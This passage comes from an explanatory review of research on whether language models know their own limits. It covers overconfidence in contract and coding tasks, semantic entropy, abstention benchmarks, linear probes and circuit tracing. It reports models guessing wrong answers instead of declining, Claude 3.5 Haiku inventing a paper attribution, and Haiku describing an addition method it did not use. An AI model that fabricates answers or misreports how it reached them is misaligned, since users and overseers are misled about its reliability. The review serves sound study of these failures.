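By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to decline about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. Across 512 sequences of contracts, no model fully overcame its overconfidence. After eight contracts, all still predicted success on more than half of the tasks.

Sonnet 3.5 made more money without getting any better at telling which contracts it could complete. To see how, let h be the share of feasible contracts that a model accepts and f the share of infeasible ones. Since half of the contracts are feasible, its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

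(h − f)/2.

A model that accepts every contract has h = f = 1 and earns nothing. Suppose it starts declining the contracts it is least confident about, and accepts 65% of the feasible ones and 35% of the others (invented figures). It now earns 15 cents per contract because it requires more confidence before accepting, although it ranks the contracts exactly as before.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. The models chose badly mainly because their estimates were too high. The stated probabilities also predict what the models will do, which suggests that they reflect real estimates.

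### Confidence during long tasks

The third experiment tracked models' confidence during longer tasks. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, worked on 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per problem, such as opening a file or running a test. After every call, and again after the model submitted its solution, the researchers asked it to estimate the probability that it would succeed.

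Most models' predictions did not improve as the models learned more about the problem, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures at the end than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

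The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking the problems they would solve above the ones they would fail, then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it later rose slowly on the problems they were failing, which narrowed the difference. Several Sonnet models regained some of their earlier ranking accuracy when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished solution, so a separate review at the end may be more informative than a running estimate.

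These experiments didn't compare models with people, so they don't show that models know their limits less well than people do. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models judged their chances on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may be more or less overconfident. Automatic tests decided which solutions counted as successes, so if a test rejected a correct solution, the model would look more overconfident than it was.

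### Confidence in a whole kind of work

A company that wants to use a model for thousands of similar cases needs to know how well the model will do on that kind of work overall. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied this by testing four models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets. The models used tables of data to predict things such as whether a flight will be late or whether a patient has diabetes. The strongest model was GPT-4o, so the results are most informative about older and smaller systems.

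The researchers described each dataset to a model and asked how well it would do. GPT-4o's self-ratings were somewhat useful, but the smaller models' ratings had little or no relation to how well they did.

The spread of a model's predictions was a much better guide. A model that gives almost every patient the same risk of diabetes probably can't tell the patients apart. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of its predictions accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance between datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the figure was 27%. GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.72 across all tasks, but 0.84 on those where its predictions had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. A company can make this check before it knows any of the correct answers. There were clear exceptions, however. Ren and colleagues recommend using the check to screen out poor candidates, then testing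 against known outcomes before any important use.

A good result on one task was weak evidence of how well GPT-4o-mini would do on others in the same dataset. Only 19% of the variation in its performance was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within them. Some tasks were harder, and when the researchers measured performance relative to a conventional statistical model trained on the data, the share between datasets rose to 53%. The model was better at some subjects than others, but a hospital that found it good at predicting diabetes couldn't assume it would predict another condition well from the same records.

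The models' probabilities for individual cases were badly calibrated, and on many tasks they were consistently too high or too low. Even so, predictions near 0 or 1 were right more often than those near 0.5. A prediction's distance from 0.5 separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of nearly 0.9 on the best tasks and about 0.4, which is below chance, on the worst. This measure was less reliable on tasks where the model made more errors.

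### Predicting a judge's grade

More recent evidence is more favourable to large reasoning models. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, asked 11 open models to predict, before answering, whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The judge was another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which received the reference answers where the datasets had them. The questions covered medical diagnosis, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university examinations. The aim was to let a small model on a phone answer what it can and send the rest to a larger model.

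Large models, and reasoning models in particular, often predicted their own grades well. Small models typically did no better than random guessing, and sometimes did worse. These results varied greatly between datasets.

Barkan and colleagues had found no such advantage for reasoning models. The difference may be due to the tasks. A reasoning model can largely work out an exam question before it predicts its grade, but it can't finish a 70-step software job by reasoning alone.

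Ashley and colleagues measured how often the predicted grade was correct, which can overstate how well a model distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. If the judge grades 80% of a model's mathematics answers as bad, the model can reach 80% accuracy by always predicting "bad", even though its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

The same caution applies to the "report card" that the researchers added to the prompt, which listed the model's most common grade on each dataset. It improved small models' predictions by up to 55% on average. But a model can use the card just by recognising the type of question. That is enough to send mathematics questions to a larger model, but not to identify a bad answer in a subject where the model usually does well.

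### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask a question several times and check whether the answers agree. A model that doesn't know when a museum opened may say March on one attempt and June on the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They measure the disagreement between answers in three steps:

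1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another program does this by checking whether each answer implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and highest when every answer means something different. The table shows three possible sets of ten answers to the museum question, in which no two answers have the same wording.

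| Meaning of the ten answers | Entropy by exact wording | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All March | 2.30 | 0 |
| Seven March, two May, one June | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Ten different months | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The method needs the second step because "It opened in March" and "The opening was in March" mean the same thing in different words. A measure based on wording would treat a model that knows the answer like one that is guessing.

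A system can withhold an answer, or pass the question to a person, when the entropy is above a chosen threshold. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on token probabilities, and that answering selectively raised accuracy. The method works with different models and needs no retraining. Its main drawback is the extra computation, since generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, and comparing them adds more.

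Grouping can be difficult when answers partly agree. "In March" and "in spring" are compatible but don't mean the same thing, and strict grouping has to treat them as either identical or different. A later paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, uses softer groups and a broader family of entropy measures.

Long answers raise another problem, because a biography may contain 20 correct facts and one invented date. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a set of methods for detecting hallucinations, looks for words that are unusual compared with other answers to the same question. It pools the answer with the samples and estimates the probability of each word as

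(count + 1)/(total words + vocabulary size).

Suppose the pool has 200 words and a vocabulary of 50. A year that appears ten times has an estimated probability of 11/250, or 4.4%. A year that appears only once has a probability of 2/250, or 0.8%, and is more suspicious. The method also groups words with very similar meanings, so that a synonym doesn't count as an anomaly. It is quick and easy to interpret, but it ignores word order, so "Smith sued Jones" and "Jones sued Smith" would get the same score.

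### Errors that a model repeats

All of these comparisons miss a mistake that a model makes every time. If a model always recommends the same outdated drug dose, ten samples will agree and the semantic entropy will be zero. The outdated dose would therefore pass the safety gate that the clinical review recommends building from this method, because the review treats agreement as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy.

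A simplified case shows how much this matters. Assume that a model's right answers always agree with one another, that its arbitrary errors always disagree, and that a share c of its errors are consistent. An arbitrary error then always ranks below a right answer, while a consistent error ties with it. Since ties count as half, the AUROC is

(1 − c) + c/2 = 1 − c/2.

If 40% of the errors are consistent, the AUROC can't exceed 0.8, however many samples the user takes. Suppose such a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Withholding every answer on which the samples disagree removes 12 errors and leaves 8 among 88 answers, so accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. The samples agree on all the remaining errors, so a user who has learned to trust agreement may check them less carefully.

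A model's low success rate on a question doesn't show whether comparing its repeated answers will expose the errors. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on every attempt, both when asked for a person's birthday and when asked to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The birthdays all differed, which would have warned anyone who asked more than once, but the ten letter counts took only two values. If nine of those counts had been the same, the entropy of the answers would have been only 0.33 nats.

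Theories about the causes of errors help predict whether a model will repeat an error or give different answers when asked again. Guesses about missing facts tend to vary, because nothing in the training data favours one answer. A bias towards common text skews every attempt in the same direction, as when GPT-4 counted the letters in a string of 29 and gave the more common number, 30. A false claim that many websites repeat should also produce consistent errors. Rewording the question may expose some of these consistent errors. Asking a different model also helps, but only to a limited extent, because models often make the same mistakes.

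### Declining to answer

A model can also act on its own uncertainty by saying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with factual questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. The main measure of restraint is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that weren't correct:

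guessing rate = incorrect/(incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The firm Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, calls this the hallucination rate. It reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google's models had far lower rates in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

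Two hypothetical models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one guesses 59% of the time and the other 4% of the time, and every guess is wrong, so a user gets about 24 wrong answers from the first model and about 2 from the second.

| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Questions declined | 16.4 | 38.4 |
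| Share of given answers that are right | 72% | 97% |

Both models have an accuracy of 60%, the only figure an ordinary benchmark would report. But a user would find errors in more than a quarter of the first model's answers and in about one in 40 of the second's.

The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right one adds, which in Kalai and colleagues' scheme is the penalty for a confidence threshold of 50%. If c is the percentage correct and g is the guessing rate, the net score is c − g(100 − c). We can use this formula and the leading models' published scores to work out what they did on every 100 questions, with figures rounded below.

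| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share of right answers among right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard at that point, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. That may be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but probably not for a pharmacist.

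Argon's 4% is the best rate, but the rate alone doesn't show how useful a model is. Argon's net score wasn't among the three highest, the lowest of which was 46. With so few wrong answers, it must have answered no more than about 49% of the questions correctly. It may have known fewer answers than Carbon or withheld more of those it knew. A tester could find out by rerunning the questions and requiring an answer to each. Any extra right answers, beyond those expected from lucky guesses, would reflect knowledge that the model had withheld.

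A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model with 20 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 72 refusals would have a rate of only 10%, although more than a quarter of its answers were wrong. A high rate can also be misleading. If a model answered all of 100 questions and got 95 right, its rate would be 100%, because all five of its failures would be wrong answers.

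Calling a wrong answer a "guess" also assumes that the model was unsure, which the test can't check. The model may instead have learned a false fact and be as confident in it as in a true one. An instruction to decline when unsure would prevent few errors of this kind.

Models guess less than they did when the test began. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. On the questions they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 guessed 81% of the time instead of declining to answer, and Grok 4 guessed 64% of the time. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers and 39 right ones per 100 questions. Only three leading models had a net score above zero. By October 2026, Carbon had scored 54 on an edition from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

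*AA-Omniscience* suggests that cautious models with limited knowledge can still be useful for work with tools, where "I don't know" can trigger a search. A confident wrong answer would prevent that search.

### Training models to express doubt

Ordinary grading rewards guessing, so one remedy is to change the reward. Suppose a model gives an answer along with a confidence q, and the answer has a probability p of being right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q makes no difference, and training gives the model no reason to state it accurately. A developer can subtract the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is the Brier score for that answer. The average penalty is then

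p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The average penalty is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model can't gain by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and giving it a confidence of zero.

A model trained this way need not withhold any answers, because the user decides how much confidence to require. The training requires questions whose answers a person or program can check. The model's confidence could also become accurate on mathematics but remain too high on contracts.

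Ashley and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained four small models, with 0.9 to 8 billion parameters, on past questions to predict the judge's grades. Accuracy rose by up to 52% on average, about as much as with report cards, and the trained models didn't need a card in every prompt. But neither method helped reliably with scientific programming. The researchers suspect that the judge couldn't grade those answers well enough, so the models learned from poor labels.

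Abstention training rewards a model for declining to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Some of the answers it withholds would have been right. Suppose a model with accurate confidence is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 70% chance on each of 30, and a 20% chance on each of the other 30.

| Confidence required | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost |
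|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 59 | 11 | 30 | 6 |
| 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 27 |

Moving to a 50% threshold avoids 24 errors and loses 6 right answers. Raising the threshold to 90% avoids only 9 more errors and loses another 21 right answers, so it makes sense only where errors do serious harm.

Two of Google's models give some idea of how many right answers are lost when a model guesses less. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the guessing rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on the same test barely changed, from 56% to 55%. The newer model therefore gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only one fewer right answer. It may also have been able to answer more questions correctly than its predecessor, in which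 case it withheld more right answers than the one-point drop suggests. Even so, most of the guesses it no longer made must have been wrong.

The best amount of guessing differs between tasks. A request for possible causes of a machine fault calls for speculation, while a question about a drug dose doesn't. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore measure the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge separately from ability. In their model, more ability always helps, but each task has a lower and an upper limit for the tendency, and success is likely only between them. With θ as the strength of the tendency, L and U as the two limits, and σ as an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, the chance of success is proportional to

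σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)),

where a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits.

The researchers used easy questions so that a lack of ability wouldn't decide the result. They pushed models from six families towards more or less of this tendency and three others, including risk aversion. Estimates of these tendencies from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. The tendencies and measures of ability together predicted success better than either did alone.

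## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers who have a copy of a model can also check the numbers it computes before it answers for signs of an error. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers that each produce 2,048 numbers per token.

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one piece of information from these numbers. To build a probe that predicts success, a researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the activations from one layer just before each answer begins, and records which answers were right. A standard statistical method then chooses a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high before right answers and low before wrong ones. With activations h₁ to hₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the predicted chance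 of success is

σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b),

where b is a constant and the S-shaped curve σ converts the sum into a probability. The researcher tests the probe on questions that had no part in choosing the weights. The model itself stays the same throughout.

### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Darade and Thorat (2026) demonstrated this in *Represented Is Not Computed* with small networks trained to find the digit at position D of a number N in base B, given N, B and D. The textbook method is to divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255/16 rounds down to 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15.

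Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on new problems. At D's position in the prompt, linear probes recovered B^D almost perfectly and N/B^D nearly as well, as if the networks followed the textbook steps. But probes could also recover much of this information from untrained networks with random weights.

Darade and Thorat tested what information the networks used by swapping it between problems. While a network worked on one problem, they replaced the information its answer drew from D's position in the prompt with what it would have drawn from that position in a second problem. If this information included N/B^D, a second problem with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but neither ever did. When only D differed, 99.84% of answers changed to the second problem's answer. The networks' answers therefore drew only D from that position, although a probe could read N/B^D there.

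Probes can also mislead when two groups of examples differ in more than one way. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. The model flagged only 45% of the hazards, but a probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers concluded that the model had nearly perfect knowledge that its answers didn't reflect. However, a physician had written 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Knowledge of hazards may account for some of the rest, but the overall AUROC doesn't show how much.

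Detecting an error inside the network is also easier than correcting it. Basu and colleagues' most successful method adjusted the activations as the model wrote. It fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of 65 correct detections.

### Predicting success before an answer begins

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, the probes predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right, with an average AUROC of 0.80 over three mathematics tests. Predictors that used only the question's words scored 0.72, and those that used only its length scored 0.66.

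On programming problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, while a prediction from the question's words alone reached 0.86. Much of what looks like a model's knowledge of its own limits may therefore be information about which topics are hard. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a larger gap, 0.88 for a probe and 0.66 for prompt length, but prompt length is a weaker baseline than the question's words.

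Lugoloobi and colleagues also had difficulty ratings for about 4,000 competition problems, based on secondary-school students' results. Probes recovered these ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but were worse at recovering how often the model itself would solve a problem, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the student-based ratings did.

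When GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, reasoned for longer, the correlation between the difficulty a probe predicted for the model and students' difficulty ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model still wrote the most reasoning on problems that students found hard, including ones it could easily solve. A user who treats long reasoning as a sign of error would therefore often check answers that are probably correct.

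### Moving a probe to other settings and tasks

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that success becomes harder to predict as a model reasons more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC over MATH, GSM8K and AIME fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one. The results for individual benchmarks, which also include AMC competition problems, are less uniform.

| Test | Test problems | Low | Medium | High |
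|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At the high setting, the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC there depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. AMC gives much better evidence of a decline, while MATH shows no decline. A more flexible, non-linear probe, which the researchers suggest recovers some of the lost accuracy, did worse than the linear one on both MATH and GSM8K, and its higher average came from the same two AIME failures.

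Probes usually lose accuracy on new questions too, even within mathematics.

| Model | Trained and tested on MATH | Trained on GSM8K, tested on MATH | Trained and tested on GSM8K | Trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.739 | 0.589 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.845 | 0.662 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
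| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.860 | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.692 |

The drop is small for the Qwen model, but the DeepSeek probe trained on MATH is close to chance on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, while probes trained on several datasets together scored between 0.73 and 0.91.

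How much a probe adds also depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with predictors based on a question's words, length, topic and expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, which could be chance. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21 to 25 points on two public question sets, and most of the probe's advantage transferred between datasets. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly. This training may have strengthened the signal, and Kazei found no similar step in the reports on the other models.

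Probes may be most useful for detecting errors that a model repeats, since comparing several answers can't reveal them. According to *The Confidence Manifold*, probes beat semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions but only matched it on ordinary ones. Probes can also predict correctness before an answer appears. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), one did so with an AUROC of 0.76 after 48 tokens of reasoning. A classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.64, but a language model trained to make the prediction from the same text did about as well as the probe.

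### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Circuit tracing is an attempt to follow the steps a network takes to reach an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers replace part of a model with a more readable substitute, trained to produce nearly the same results. The substitute consists of features, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a person's name or a sum ending in 5. They then graph how the features affected one another on a single prompt. Because the substitute is imperfect, they check the graph by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

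*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features are active by default when a user asks something, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the familiar-name and known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

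The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. The answer was plausible because the model associated Karpathy with that field. His name had activated some familiar-name features, which held back the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

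This account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the graph suggests it would. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes.

Other research supports the link between recognising a name and deciding to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* independently found similar signals and steered a model to refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Simple measures of activation concentration separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model.

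Brzezinka found that a model's recognition of a name did little to predict whether its answer would be right. Under strict grading, the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 19. The recognition signal also rarely affected what the models did. In 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once.

The default refusal in Haiku isn't a general property of language models. In Kazei's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Kazei then adjusted the model's activations to make refusal more likely. Most of the invented answers then opened like refusals, but only about a third continued as real refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing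 the activations worked just as well. The opposite adjustment turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact, so it changed whether the model attempted an answer without removing the facts it had.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path looks up the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

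When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Their graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process. A model's clear explanation of a method is therefore weak evidence that it used that method.

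Studies of other models found related mechanisms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, including some for the last digit of a sum and others for its tens digit. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) used probes on Qwen3-4B and found that information about digit sums and carries appeared together in the later layers. This is consistent with parallel computation, but probes alone can't establish that the network uses the information they detect.

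The last-digit feature in Haiku also works outside arithmetic questions. It became active when the model had to work out the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general addition circuit justifies trust in new sums as long as the model keeps using that circuit and the circuit controls the answer. This condition matters in word problems, where the models that subtracted five small kiwis from 190 did the arithmetic correctly even though the problem called for no subtraction.

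### A network small enough to measure

In a large model, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task needs, so they can't check which are missing. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem with an artificial game for small networks:

1. In each round, the network sees a board of four weights, each in one of five slots. The lower-level task is to add up the weights in each slot.
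2. Only the sum for slot 1 matters. It makes the board low, neutral or high.
3. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it as it was.
4. The upper task is to predict whether the next board will be low, neutral or high. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on.

Tsiokos trained the networks only on the predictions, then used linear probes to look for the five sums. The probes could read the sum for slot 1 on 26–37% of boards before training and 97–98% after. For the other four slots, which the predictions never need, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe still recovered those sums on about 38% of boards, so some of the information remained in a less accessible form. In another version of the game, where any slot could matter, linear probes recovered all five sums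 on 88–95% of boards.

The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that knew the current board but ignored all earlier ones. Tsiokos then constructed sequences that began with a low or high board and continued with up to eight neutral ones. In the worst cases, the networks assigned about 0.25 of the total probability to the wrong outcomes. That is the full difference between the "on" and "off" probabilities, so the networks predicted roughly as if the switch were in the wrong position. Ordinary tests contain few long runs of neutral boards because each board has a one in four chance of being neutral, which makes the chance of eight in a row 1 in 65,536.

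A second group of errors involved single boards. Three networks from a later experiment put 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards in the wrong category. Nearly all of these boards had sums close to a cutoff between categories.

Further experiments changed one part of the system at a time:

- Some networks learned to output the sums as well as the prediction, but the prediction couldn't draw on that output. They misread between 331 and 725 boards. Connecting the two reduced this to between 39 and 117.
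- With the exact sums as input, networks misread at most 2 boards when each possible sum had its own input unit. They misread between 10 and 317 when the same sums arrived as fractions.
- A network that computed every sum correctly lost most of this ability after one training step on the prediction alone. Only 5 to 518 of 1,555 test cases remained correct with the standard training method.

The networks in each comparison trained on the same data, so the coverage gaps Gans describes can't explain the differences between them. But some networks with exact sums still made errors that Tsiokos couldn't explain.

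The toy task shows that a network can have a tiny average error and a readable copy of the quantity it needs, but still fail on particular inputs. The experiment can't show how common such failures are in large models, or whether they have the same causes. These networks had about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos trained only three for each condition. Large models also learn many tasks at once, so one task may require a quantity that another doesn't.

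### Different units for different domains

If different tasks depend on different parts of a network, a model could be strong in one domain and weak in another. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a division in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

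For each task, researchers wrote pairs of problems with a small difference that changed the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change and selected the top 0.1%. The selected neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains.

The researchers then replaced the selected neurons' values with those from the other problem in the pair. This lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points in other domains. The separation between domains was clearest for language and weakest for physical and social reasoning. In GPT-2, an old model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, only language was separate from the rest. Shared vocabulary within each domain is therefore unlikely to explain the full pattern.

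These results make uneven competence between domains easier to understand, but they don't show that separate neurons cause it. The models averaged between 81% and 85% in each of the four domains, and the researchers analysed only problems that the models solved. A division into four domains also can't explain why a model fails one calculation and solves another that looks just like it.

### Using probes in practice

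Building a probe requires access to the model's activations. Open models provide this access, but most customers of closed models receive only the output. They have to rely on the developer, on the model's stated confidence or repeated answers, or on separate predictors that use features of the task.

Where activations are available, running a probe takes little compute because it needs only one pass over the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose a model and reasoning setting for each MATH problem. Their system matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting for about $13 instead of $40. But the medium setting alone scored 91.4% for about $12, so most of the saving was possible without a probe.

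The company needs to test a probe on the tasks where it will use it, compare it with a predictor that uses only the prompt, and retest it whenever the model or its reasoning setting changes. The test must include enough failures. If a model is right 98% of the time, 100 questions will produce only about two errors, as few as in the AIME test, and getting 100 errors would take about 5,000 questions.

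Even a good probe will miss many errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and a probe with an AUROC of about 0.8 flags 55 of the errors and 135 of the 900 right answers. These figures are invented but realistic. Someone then has to check 190 answers. The other 810 still contain 45 errors, so 5.6% of the unchecked answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all the answers.

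## Experiments on how people judge model output

A probe or a confidence score can flag a doubtful answer, but a person usually has to decide what to do about it. People can avoid a model's errors by predicting which tasks it will fail and doing those themselves, or by noticing a wrong answer when they read it. Most experiments on these two skills used models from 2022 to 2024, so their figures for model accuracy are out of date. The findings about people are probably less dated, although people may judge models differently as they gain experience.

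### Inferring one ability from another

Nobody can try a model on every task, so users generalise from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use two imaginary models to show how this can go wrong. Both are perfect at arithmetic. Model 1 can do nothing else, while Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who sees that Model 1 can only do arithmetic will give it only arithmetic and get no errors. A user who concludes that Model 2 is good at all mathematics will give it all three subjects, and if these are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 on every question, but it makes more errors in use because, as with Gans's bridge, the user doesn't know where the gaps are.

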